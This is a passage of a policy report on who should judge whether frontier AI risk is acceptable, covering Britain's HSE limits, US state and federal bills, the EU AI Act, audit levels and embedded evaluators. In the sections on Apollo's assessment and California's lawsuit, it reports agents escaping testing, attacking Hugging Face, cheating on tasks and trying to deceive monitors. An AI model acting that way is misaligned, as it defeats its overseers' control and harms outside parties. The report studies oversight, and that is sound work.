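| Death of any individual | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because it covers people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

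HSE based its guideline figure for accidents that kill 50 or more people on a political decision about the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Officials had studied the danger to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the results, and ministers concluded that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE warns that the figure applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam.

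Operators in the middle group must stay below a limit and also reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 court ruling, an operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 people. That is within the limit. A new safety system would halve the chance and last 20 years, so it would prevent an expected

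50 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 = 0.05 deaths.

In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1m, which makes the system's benefit about £50,000 without discounting future benefits. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a £60,000 system, but ALARP would probably require it. A cost of £5m would be grossly disproportionate. HSE sets no fixed multiple of the benefit at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so operators and inspectors have to argue about cases in the middle.

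HSE also doesn't allow operators to refuse a precaution because they can't afford it, since this would give an advantage to companies with less money for safety. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, allows the company to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

HSE writes that these upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often matters more. Inspectors usually first check whether an operator follows established good practice. They compare costs and risks explicitly when good practice doesn't exist or isn't good enough, which HSE thinks is especially likely with new hazards. The courts ultimately decide whether an operator has done enough, but HSE notes that they have given little guidance on what the duty means.

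The framework has lasted. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles, though it was also reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

HSE's limits are useful only if someone can estimate the risk, and AI developers have no long accident record. Suppose a regulator applied the Canvey guideline to AI and lowered the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then have to be rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year. Nobody could show convincingly whether a new model met that standard.

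Yet the lack of a record may be a reason to want a separate judge. When there isn't enough data to settle a question, the answer depends more on judgement, and a developer's hopes can influence it more. In Gujarat, auditors misreported even measurements that anyone with the right equipment could have repeated. A long record doesn't always protect people either, since the Nimrod's three decades of flying helped persuade people that they needn't look closely for danger. Still, an independent judge would have as little data as the developer, so it could remove a bias without being able to estimate the risk well.

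AI also changes much faster than oil platforms do. Seven years passed between the Piper Alpha disaster and the full introduction of safety cases offshore, whereas OpenAI judged its safeguards adequate 25 days after warning that Astra might have Critical capability. A slow regulator could still be examining one model after the developer has moved on to the next.

But frequent releases also give a developer more occasions to profit from a lenient reading of its own rules. Releases come too quickly for a full outside investigation of every model, but a judge could borrow a quicker method from Gujarat, choosing a random sample of a developer's safety tests and having another team repeat them without warning. The median back-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit. This would work best for tests with repeatable results, such as whether a filter blocks a set of dangerous requests.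 It would work less well for finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the model might recognise the second test as easily as the first.

The shortage of expertise is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and engineering colleges to check them. Assigning AI evaluators at random would make little difference while METR carries out most of the published reviews. A central fund and repeated tests could work with only a few evaluators. But a judge that can't follow a developer's argument may end up relying on the developer's staff, as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

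Advocates of a separate judge can answer that outsiders will stay inexperienced as long as companies make all the decisions. Delegation probably contributed to the FAA's poor understanding of MCAS, and Cullen's plan included specialist inspectors from the start. This is a good argument for building up an independent body, but a weaker one for giving it a binding vote before it has the staff to use one well. Duflo and colleagues think audit assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. The same applies to AI evaluators, who would need time to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models.

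Finally, harm from AI may reach people far from the company that causes it. British ministers could decide what risk was tolerable at Canvey Island because they answered to the people who lived there. A cyberattack using an American model could shut down hospitals in Kenya, where patients have no vote in American elections. A national regulator would represent only some of the people at risk. If it was much stricter than regulators elsewhere, developers might also move their work abroad.

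But the developer represents even fewer of those people. HSE sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers because the risk is imposed on the public, as it would be on the hospital patients. A regulator in one country would be an imperfect judge on their behalf, but at least its revenue would not depend on the release.

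## Laws and agreements that give outsiders a part in the decision

Lawmakers have so far mostly let developers decide whether the risk from their new AI models is acceptable. They have instead required developers to publish their frameworks, report incidents and, in some places, submit to audits. The European Union's AI Act, a bill in the US Congress and a lawsuit in California could each let someone other than the developer decide how much risk is too much. Some developers have also voluntarily given outside assessors access. The table sorts these arrangements by the five decisions involved: setting the limit, testing, writing the argument, judging it and enforcing the result.

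| Arrangement | What moves to outsiders | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Part of enforcement | Limit, testing, argument and verdict |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Part of enforcement, with annual audits from 2028 | Limit, testing, argument and verdict |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement, and the power to run tests and reject a verdict after release | First choice of limit, most testing, argument, first verdict |
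| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Judging the largest developers' frameworks, and enforcement | Writing the framework, and the verdict on each model |
| White House Accord | Part of testing, by voluntary promise | Everything else |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Part of testing | Everything else |
| California's suit against OpenAI | A court's judgement of past training and testing | Current decisions, unless the court orders changes |

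### State laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m for each violation.

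SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1bn in damage. The definition specifies which harms developers should plan for but not what probability of them is acceptable, so each company still sets its own limit. The reasoning is that governments don't yet know enough to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench bad policy and rules made too late may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. The report argues that the law shouldn't be treated as final.

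California can penalise a developer for breaking its own rules or misleading the public about its risks, but not for choosing a loose limit. A developer can also change its rules, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, which would probably have been lawful under this provision if the company had explained the change.

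The law does change who settles a dispute over wording. When critics claimed that OpenAI had misread its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, they could only argue with the company. Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask a court to interpret the disputed sentence. Courts can do this best when the sentence is precise. A court could easily determine whether a model lied more than half the time on a named test, but it would struggle to decide whether a company had "sufficiently minimized" a risk. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague promises.

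SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. They may report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel. These protections would help an employee who wanted to tell the state that an unsafe release had been approved, but they don't cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator. They would therefore have been of limited use in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which partly concerned contact with outside safety organisations.

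New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, which is very close to deciding what risk is acceptable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to SB 53, which has no such ban.

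Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits starting in 2028. Their value will depend a good deal on the standard the auditors apply. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find broken commitments, but has to pass a company that met its commitments, even if it committed to little.

California legislators have also taken up two bills about assessors. AB 1405 concerns the registration and conduct of AI auditors. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that could certify developers, who would then get some protection in lawsuits. Under that original plan, the private bodies would make the fourth decision, judging the argument, but only for developers that sought certification. The legal protection would give developers a reason to seek it, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

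### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control and help with weapons or cyberattacks. Most leading companies have signed a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

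Under the Code, each developer writes and explains its own acceptance criteria, and goes ahead only if its model meets them. It normally also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. Up to this point, the European procedure looks much like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though it requires more documentation.

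The European Commission, by contrast, can disagree with a developer about whether a risk is acceptable. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself or through appointed experts, and require access to the source code. If the results give serious cause for concern, it can tell the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model, or take it off the market. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20bn, the maximum would be €600m, a far stronger reason to comply than California's $1m.

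The Commission can therefore overturn a developer's verdict, but usually only after release. By then somebody may already have misused the model, and if the developer has published the model's files, a recall can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded. The Act also sets no figure for tolerable risk, so the Commission would have to justify its judgement case by case, and the EU's courts could review it. The Commission's orders cover only the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep using it in its laboratory in San Francisco, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

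### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The bill places heavier duties on larger developers.

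amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter that is critical of the bill, sets out the details. Large developers would publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers, meaning those with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would judge whether the framework, if the developer kept to it, would be enough to keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low. The judgement would also cover the company's internal use of its models. The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers.

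The verifier would judge whether a company's promises were good enough, whereas a compliance audit checks only whether the company kept them. No American state law requires anyone outside the company to judge whether the promises are good enough. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the verification model and lobbies for it, describes the standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" and notes that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate.

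But the verifier would judge a framework rather than a particular model, so it would not necessarily have had a say in releasing GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether this matters depends on how much discretion the verifier lets a framework leave to the company. A strict verifier might refuse to approve a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" until the company replaced it with something a third party could apply. The company would still make the real decision if the verifier were lenient. Reviewing frameworks is practical because one careful review could cover many releases.

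Letting developers choose their own verifier is a weakness. Suppose that six organisations hold licences, and that each independently has a 20% chance of being willing to pass an inadequate framework. If Commerce assigned a verifier at random, the framework would have a 20% chance of passing. If the developer could sound out all six before hiring one, it would have about a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of finding at least one willing to pass it. The bill has provisions on conflicts of interest, and the threat of losing a licence should make each verifier stricter. But Gujarat's pollution auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their licences for doing so.

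The newsletter warns of the opposite problem, a shortage of verifiers. If only a few organisations qualify and each takes months to respond, a new company could run out of money while it waits, and the shortage would have the same effect as a ban. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Government Accountability Office to study the verifiers' capacity and independence every year, and by exempting smaller developers from verification. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks third-party audits alone aren't enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

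The government's own power to intervene would be narrow. The bill lets it impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent, subject to administrative and judicial review. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before that point. As the bill stands, if a verifier found a serious flaw, the government could do little about it until it became an emergency.

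The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped in September for a November committee hearing and thought the wider package of AI bills might be ready for a floor vote in December. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would then lose some of their present role in exchange for a federal judgment of whether safety frameworks are adequate. Whether that is a good trade depends on how strict the verifiers are.

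### How much an audit can establish

"Audit" can mean very different things in different laws. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust what the company says.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
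| 2, moderate | Months; training logs, full safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
| 3, high | Years; all models, processes and relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

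At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the second, the auditor might report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Only the second finding gives the public much information about how the company makes decisions.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. They compared level 4 to the verification of arms control treaties, where each side assumes the other may cheat.

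The cost estimates are rough, but they suggest that money isn't the main obstacle to these audits. If a level 3 audit cost $5m a year, a developer just large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it. Companies are likely to object more to giving auditors access than to paying them.

The levels also measure confidence in the audit's conclusions, not safety, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Even after a level 4 audit, the third parties who rely on it would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, unless a law or regulator had already set a limit.

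### The White House Accord and the embedded assessments

On 29 September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the signatories agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord is not binding, so a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

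Sam Altman had already promised something more specific. On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of employees, he pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase, with four assessors:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them.
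- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to judge its models' alignment late in training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

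Apollo's team alone will spend about 24 person-months on this work, six times what outside reviewers spent on Google DeepMind's safety case. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests don't draw out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their written reasoning would reveal it. If any of these claims turned out to be false, OpenAI would have to rethink part of its case for using the models.

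Apollo also got better publication terms than some earlier evaluators. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

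thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further restriction: Apollo may publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If it had no logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would learn that the two disagreed or that something was missing, but nobody would decide who was right.

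OpenAI has some good reasons for limits. The assessors also work with its competitors, and companies fear that evaluators could pass trade secrets to rivals. An attestation rule also protects readers from office rumors. But the company under assessment decides what it will attest to, and the only consequence of refusing is whatever suspicion that creates.

Critics mostly object that the access is much narrower than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive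 conversation. An employee therefore couldn't warn Apollo quietly, although some employees could still go to the attorney general.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for checking key claims.

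The scope of the assessments may matter more than the Slack messages. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Apollo's access to training data and monitoring records resembles level 2 of Brundage and colleagues' audit levels, but a level 2 audit would also examine records of how managers decided to release a model. Transluce may get closer to this in early 2027, when it hopes to study how test results inform release decisions. For now, it can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

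The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni says that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all, given what Altman had promised, and says nobody had a good answer. Mowshowitz shares the complaint but is glad the assessments are happening, since no one forced OpenAI to arrange them. Both views seem reasonable, because the assessors will probably learn things the public would otherwise never hear, but OpenAI has still delivered less than Altman described.

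Even with full employee access, the assessors would not have had a vote. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm the company's safety claims or provide additional evidence on them. Under this definition, an assessor supplies evidence and OpenAI decides what to do with it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

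On the same day that OpenAI announced the assessments, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is addressed to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It names two laws on its first page, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. Neither is specific to AI, and SB 53 doesn't appear alongside them. (The Unfair Competition Law can cover breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still come into the case that way.)

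In part of the suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his claim that the models in fact fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. To rule on this part, a judge would compare OpenAI's statements with what happened. The judge wouldn't need to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a company can mislead people about a small risk as well as a large one.

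In its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. To rule on that argument, a judge would have to weigh benefits against risks to the public, as OpenAI's leaders do when they accept a residual risk. California is therefore asking the court to judge the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards as well as its compliance and disclosure. It isn't asking the court to decide whether any particular model is safe enough to release. The suit concerns how OpenAI develops, trains and tests models, and California acknowledges in the complaint that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it sells.

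California's suit against OpenAI covers conduct that someone reviewing only releases would never see. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the company had not made public. But courts rule late, and those incidents had all happened before any judge saw the case.

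The fines are small. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and there are two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could reach a much higher figure by counting violations differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as one. The other remedies matter more. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants an order requiring the company to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. With such an order, a judge could enforce the standard for safe testing and hold OpenAI in contempt if it fell short.

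OpenAI's main public reply is that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins by their own models. The reply is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant but a weaker defence of the conduct, because American courts have sometimes held that a whole industry was too careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugboats lost because the boats carried no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs at the time didn't either. The case concerned a different area of law, so it may not help California much.

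OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. Bonta's office disputes the last point, saying OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, which "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court had ruled on these allegations when the suit became public. If the two sides settle, they will negotiate the standard themselves, and the judge may never have to weigh the risk.

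### Money, appointment, publication and the power to stop

Whether these outsiders are independent depends on who pays them, who picks them, who controls what they publish and what happens if they object. The European Commission does best on the first two because it can test a model at public expense with experts it chooses. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire a verifier from a licensed list, much as companies hire financial auditors. In the embedded assessments, OpenAI chose the four assessors and supplies the models, tools and computing power they need.

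The assessors differ widely in how much they depend on developers. METR is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. It has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits, and it still needs the companies' permission to see anything important. Goodfire is a business that sells its methods. Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5bn. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but it is still awkward for a company to assess a developer that might one day own it.

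Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for auditors as the stakes rise. At level 2, auditors would need several sources of income, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors. A levy on all large developers could provide the money, as the central fund did in Gujarat. The levy wouldn't stop a developer from refusing access to an auditor it disliked, so a law would also have to make access compulsory.

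Waiting periods are harder to arrange in a field this small. The contributors listed in *Trust but Verify* include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a project adviser now at OpenAI. Another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. Brundage and colleagues' paper has co-authors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which would gain work if governments adopted its advice. These are the people who know the subject, so the overlap doesn't suggest bad faith, but a strict rule against conflicts would exclude much of the available talent.

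The number of people needed is not enormous. If five developers each released four important models a year, and every release needed an assessment as large as Apollo's, which took 24 person-months, the work would take 480 person-months a year, or 40 people working full time. But METR and Redwood each sent only one researcher to the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI accompanied both of them on site. It would take some years to find 40 experienced assessors whom no developer had trained, hired or wanted to hire.

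Publication of the embedded assessments has improved, but OpenAI can still remove evidence and withhold attestations. A public authority that could compel answers would be in a stronger position, though it would also have to keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details confidential. California's suit may reveal more than any voluntary report has, because a court can order a company to hand over documents.

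Very few of these outsiders could stop a release. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties but does not approve models. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could refuse to endorse a framework, but the government could restrict a model only in an emergency. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but only after it has been released there. The embedded assessors can publish their objections, which may have some effect. After a recent outside assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, some people called for new regulation of the practice, NPR reports, though Anthropic did not need the assessors' permission to continue it.

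## What an independent decision would change about "safe enough"

If a judge whom the developer didn't control could stop a release, the verdict would still depend on the question the judge had to answer, as an example with invented risks shows.

A developer wants to release a new model. Rivals' models already make the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people 1 in 2,500, and the release would raise it to 1 in 2,000. The limit is 1 in 5,000, the figure in Britain's guideline on major industrial accidents. Three people who don't work for the developer consider the case.

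A judge of marginal risk looks only at what the new model adds:

1/2,000 − 1/2,500 = 1/10,000.

That is half the limit, so she approves the release. Someone judging total risk refuses, because 1 in 2,000 is two and a half times the limit. An auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. Staff ran the promised tests and the right people signed the report, so the auditor approves.

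All three are honest and have the same figures. They disagree because they are answering different questions. The developer's chief executive would have reached the same verdict as any one of them if he had answered the same question.

Independence matters when the risk figures are in doubt. For example, an outside team might think the model adds a risk of 1 in 4,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

| Question | If the model adds 1 in 10,000 | If it adds 1 in 4,000 |
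|---|---|---|
| Does the model add more than 1 in 5,000? | Approve | Refuse |
| Is the total risk above 1 in 5,000? | Refuse | Refuse |
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Approve | Approve |

The outside estimate changes only the verdict on marginal risk. The total was already too high, and the auditor never looks at the estimate.

### Marginal or total risk

The judge of marginal risk has a good argument for approving the new model. If she refused, the public would still face a risk of 1 in 2,500, twice the limit, and would lose any good the model might do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument about models whose files anyone can download, because a model that only repeats what is already easily available adds little danger. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework allows a similar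 comparison with other companies' public models.

The danger is what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI, instead of with what people could do without AI, can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. In the example, the 1 in 2,500 might have come from four earlier models that each added 1 in 10,000, and someone judging only marginal risk would have approved all four.

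An authority that judged total risk would have approved the first two models, which together reach the limit, and refused every model after them. That protects the public, but it gives the whole allowance to whichever companies released first, even if a later model is safer and more useful. The authority could instead divide the allowance equally among developers. If there were five, each could add a risk of 1 in 25,000, and none of the models in the example would pass. It could also make companies reapply for permission to keep selling old models. In each case, someone would have to divide the allowed risk among competitors, which no developer can do alone.

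### The burden of proof and the limit

Real estimates would be much vaguer than those in the example. Suppose the evidence puts the added risk anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000. The judge of marginal risk has to refuse if the developer must show that the risk is below 1 in 5,000, but has to approve if she must show that it is above that level.

At present, developers choose who bears this burden, and not always consistently. OpenAI treated missing evidence as reassuring when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and as a reason for caution with Astra. Google DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro but expected the case to hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that the company neither estimated the risk from those weaknesses nor explained why it was acceptable. The reviewers' rule, which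 few AI safety cases would meet today, is that nobody can accept the remaining risk while doubts that might overturn the argument are unresolved.

A safety margin is a less drastic way to put the burden on developers. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for one to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for users who get around its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often leave it out. With a tenfold margin, the developer in the example would have to bring its estimate below 1 in 50,000.

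An independent judge could also state the limit in advance. American aircraft makers know before they start designing that a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must be rarer than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI companies could have several limits, with one level of risk unacceptable in any circumstances and a lower one acceptable only with particular safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies also specify beforehand the possible outcomes of an assessment, such as going ahead, adding safeguards, withholding the model or stopping development. A developer would then find it harder to invent a new option when it disliked the result.

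The limit could also be the same for every developer. Companies now measure marginal risk against different baselines, so two of them could reach opposite verdicts on identical models. Shared rules don't automatically solve this, because their baseline can shift over time. The open-weight framework would apply the strictest checks to models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks to models well below them. As the best closed models improve, a model that would have needed a third-party audit this year might need only a simple evaluation next year, although it could do just as much damage.

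### Whose benefits and whose losses

A judge who only weighed expected costs against benefits would easily approve the release in the example. The model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of 1,000 deaths, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. At the £1m per death that Britain's HSE used in 2001, the expected harm is £100,000 a year, which is less than the benefits of almost any successful AI product. The calculation omits injuries, economic damage and public fear, but including them might not change the answer.

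A firm limit therefore treats some risks as too high to impose on people, however much others gain. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangers this uncertain and hard to price. If whoever judges the risk does count benefits, it matters a great deal whether those include the developer's profits, its customers' savings or a country's lead over its rivals. It also matters whose losses count. One established method of corporate risk management starts with how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability. A company could survive an attack that killed 1,000 strangers, so by that method it might accept a risk that the strangers would not.

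Customers may reject the developer's limit too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its software. The company requires a very low risk of injury and won't accept more than $10m in damage from faults in the agent's code.

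Google DeepMind's published safety case for that model covers only "severe harm", which its outside reviewers took to include losses above $1bn. On that reading, a $200m accident would fall outside Google DeepMind's claim, yet it would cost twenty times what RobotCorp was willing to accept. The safety case also relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model.

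RobotCorp is fictional, so the example illustrates the problem without showing what real customers demand. But a national limit on catastrophes wouldn't answer RobotCorp's question either. Barrett and colleagues want developers to tell customers how a model can fail and under what conditions their safety claims hold, as suppliers of car and railway parts do. An independent judge could make this disclosure a condition of approval.

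### Reasons and refusals

If the judge published reasons, outsiders could see which question the judge answered, how the judge dealt with weak evidence and which benefits counted. Published decisions might also give phrases like "sufficiently minimize" a settled meaning. This could take a long time, since British courts have still said little about what "reasonably practicable" requires after more than seventy years.

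Some evidence would have to stay secret. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case suggest that the developer then disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers. A judge could follow the same practice.

Barrett and colleagues would also have decision-makers record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. Decision-makers may not need to know how a test works if they have good reason to trust the result. But if the decision depends on something they don't understand, they should learn enough to understand it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide. Such a record might have shown how poorly American aviation officials understood the software on the Boeing 737 MAX, but only if the officials had realised this themselves. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding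 but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

Whether a refusal is binding may matter most to the developer. It can treat a nonbinding verdict of "not safe enough" as advice, but a binding one forces it to change the model, the evidence or the request. The safety team at RobotCorp, an imaginary company, couldn't justify using the AI agent throughout the company, so it proposed using it only for product development, with extra controls. It still lacked evidence that the controls would work, so in the end it asked only for permission to invest in them. A real developer might likewise ask to release a model to only a few hundred testers. A binding refusal also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, and it doesn't affect models used only inside the company unless the judge has authority over internal use too.

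### Let developers decide and improve

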